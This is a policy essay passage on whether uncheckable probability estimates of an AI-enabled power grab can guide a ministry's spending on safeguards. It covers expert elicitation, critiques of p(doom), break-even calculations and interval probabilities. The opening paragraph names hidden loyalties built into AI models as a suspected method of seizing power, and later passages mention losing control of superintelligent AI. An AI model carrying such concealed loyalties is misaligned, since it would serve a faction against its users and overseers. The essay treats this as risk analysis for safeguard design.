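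Using language models as simulated experts also creates a conflict of interest specific to this subject. Some of the people who might carry out an AI-enabled power grab run the companies that build these models, and one suspected method is to build hidden loyalties into the models. An organiser who asks a model how likely such loyalties are should therefore use models from several rival companies.

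## Is an uncheckable probability better than none?

Even after every available check, a ministry's probability estimate may still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The ministry can use that estimate or decide about safeguards without one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should decide without one. They are writing about human extinction, but most of their argument is also relevant to power grabs.

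### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act before asking for the evidence. A forecaster could support her figure with past cases, a theory or her own record, but they argue that none of these works for AI.

An insurer can predict car accidents from data on similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Their objection is weaker for power grabs, because forecasters can start from the rate of past coups, but it applies fully to how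 they adjust that rate for AI.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how armies and parliaments respond to AI.

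The remaining way to check a probability is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score, and conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. Their conclusion holds for machines seizing a state, but not for rare events in general. They get a trillion because the two people in their example forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 800 questions would be enough. But nobody could find 800 comparable questions about machines seizing a state.

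They also suspect that scoring rules inflate forecasts. Under a logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% does best by answering with the average, about 0.5%. That is half her higher figure but about 50 times her lower one. For setting a budget, though, the average is the right figure.

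Morgan has run expert elicitations for decades, mostly on climate and energy, but he doubts that anyone has predictive expertise when the outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, as it does at nearly every step in a coup. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, he says he wrote his 2014 article on the method's abuse because a journal editor told him that too many questionable elicitation papers were coming in. He generally prefers to show the range of experts' answers without combining them, because a combined figure may represent nobody's judgment.

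### The case for

In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave perhaps the best short defence of stating probabilities. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios had declined to say which of its scenarios were more likely. Schneider objected, in a passage that Morgan quotes, that users would have to "work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves". A ministry given no probability is in the same position, since any budget it sets for prevention implies one.

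Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a judgment of probability. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, asks how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. Their answer, in the essay, is that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle seems reasonable for a ban on open models, but it is much less persuasive against auditing an army's AI systems, which would restrict hardly anyone's freedom.

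The same problem arises in a later exchange. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as partly a prediction, and argue that keeping control of AI doesn't require drastic policy. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself recursively within about two to ten years, which would overturn their assumptions about what AI can't do. Neither side's policy makes sense without some view of how likely that is. A probability from each side would at least show how much they disagree.

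Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on terms proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000 from one adviser to another, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". The five panellists' estimates, which ran from 0.1% to 30%, differ by a factor of only 300. If all five had said "unlikely" instead, the ministry would not have seen that they disagreed.

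Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, was only 15%. Experts were bewildered, but if she hadn't given a number, nobody would have noticed how differently she used the word "optimist".

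Some defenders of these probabilities care little whether they are calibrated. *In partial defence of p(doom)* presents the figure as a good way to start a conversation about why someone believes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes a researcher who refuses to give one, on the grounds that routinely asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies that they matter more than they do. A panel can avoid much of that problem by collecting written reasons, as long as people read them.

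### A safeguard that costs one unit

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would remove half the risk of a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of the loss is p, the safeguard saves 0.5 × p × 1,000 on average, so it pays for itself when

p > 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2%

The ministry only needs to know whether p is above 0.2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a similar threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

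The table applies this test to the panel of five at different prices. Their answers were 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%.

| Cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Panellists above it | Using the mean (7.3%) | Using the median (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08% | 5 of 5 | Buy | Buy |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4 of 5 | Buy | Buy |
| 20 | 4% | 2 of 5 | Buy | Don't buy |
| 200 | 40% | 0 of 5 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

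If the cost is 0.4 or 200, the panellists' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. At 20, the decision depends on which average the organisers chose. At 1, buying is justified on either average, but both averages would be the same even if only the panellist who said 0.1% had understood the question, so the ministry has to look at the panellists' reasons.

There is still a decent case for buying at that price. If the sceptic is right, the ministry wastes half a unit, and if the most worried panellist is right, it gains 149. Even if the ministry mostly believes the sceptic, it should buy as long as it gives the 30% estimate at least about a 1-in-300 chance of being right. This is uncomfortably close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call Pascal's wager, in which a large enough loss justifies almost any spending on the word of one alarmed person. A panel can easily include such a person. *Large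 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that estimates in a survey of 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 100%, a range that includes every possible threshold for buying.

The other inputs matter as much as the probability. If the safeguard removes only 5% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 2%. Some safeguards could backfire. Putting all the strongest AI under one government office would make a coup by a company harder and a coup by the president easier. The ministry cannot judge from an estimate of the total risk whether that is a good trade.

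### Asking experts what they don't know

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn illustrates this with a die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which he calls Belief. The evidence against it is 2/6, which leaves a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

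An expert who says 25% may think she knows everything relevant, so that her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or she may have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. The ministry's 0.2% threshold lies between those last two figures, so the ministry can't use them to decide whether to buy the safeguard. But the wide gap between them is a sign that research could change her mind.

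Lohn admits that these are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. They are harder to combine than probabilities. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, and their combined Belief can range from 3% to 32%, depending on the combining rule and how much of the remainder counts as ignorance.

### Which uses survive poor calibration?

Suppose a panel gives executive coups a 6% chance, military coups 2% and coups by companies 1%, and every figure is three times too high. The order is still right, so a ministry with a fixed budget can decide where to start. But the order can be wrong if the figures are off by different factors, for instance because everyone on the panel has read a gripping story about a company's drone army. One proponent of scenarios recommends using them to raise or lower people's expectations and to win acceptance for a forecast, which troubles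 Morgan.

Elicitation can also show where experts disagree, even if they are miscalibrated. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, found elicitation well suited to this, partly because it records views that only one or two people hold. The experts in the study complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", a distinction they considered very important. Coup scholars answering questions about AI would probably want an "I don't know" option too.

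Tracking change works if the same people answer the same question every year. A rise from 2% to 6% suggests that they have seen something alarming, even if both figures are too high. The same rise is much weaker evidence if half the panel is new.

Thresholds and cost-benefit totals are far more sensitive to errors in the estimate. If a law requires audits once the panel's estimate passes 1%, a panel whose estimates are three times too high will trigger them at a true probability of 0.33%. In a cost-benefit total, a threefold error in the probability becomes a threefold error in the expected loss. A break-even test is reliable only when the estimates are far from the break-even probability. If the lowest estimate is 4% and a safeguard is worth its cost above 0.2%, buying it would be a mistake only if every panellist's estimate were more than 20 times too high. That error would be much larger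 than the pessimism Bright Line Watch's experts have shown.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but adds that the policies should help if the risk is high. Audits of military AI might meet both conditions, because they could also find foreign sabotage and ordinary faults.

### Difficulties particular to politics

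Panellists may have a stake in the answer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took this for a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. On power grabs, employees may be reluctant to accuse their own employers, which could bias their answers downward. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove much of the knowledge. Morgan brings a junior colleague who knows the literature but has no professional stake in it, and who can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Organisers could also publish the results by type of employer, so readers can see whether the answer depends on one group.

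Published forecasts may change what they predict. If a panel says 20% and parliament responds with strict audits, the power grab may never happen and the panel will look foolish. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that everyone expects a space agency to deflect. The probability of impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the mission. A panel can avoid this problem by giving separate forecasts with and without the safeguard, as in the COVID-19 policy study. A forecast could also help the plotters. Soldiers in a coup want to join the winning side, so a published 60% chance that a named president would succeed might persuade some of them to support him. That is a reason to keep such figures confidential, although secrecy makes a panel harder to trust.

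Forecasts affect later forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the medians from the extinction tournament to anchor anyone who repeats it. The paper on language models put the researchers' question to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the models may have been repeating a figure that prominent people in AI have often quoted. Morgan advises climate panels to collect each member's own assessment before the group starts work, and the same precaution would help here.

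Partisan readers may reject the panel. If it gives the sitting president a 10% chance of seizing power, his supporters will take that as an accusation, and they can point out that political scientists have been too pessimistic before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. But an explanation may not satisfy someone who distrusts the people giving it. Organisers could let both parties nominate panellists, and ask about the winner of an election before it is held. The ministry could also favour safeguards that bind every president. People who don't accept the number may still support these safeguards because they fear a president from the other party.

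Finally, a figure can lose its conditions as it spreads. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears something like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. It adds that "doom" means extinction to some people and something broader to others. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a single probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Organisers can instead publish a range, or interval probability, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses to express a lack of knowledge. They can also put the conditions and the decision in the same sentence as the number: "Under today's laws, four of our five experts put the risk by 2045 high enough to justify these audits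 at this price."
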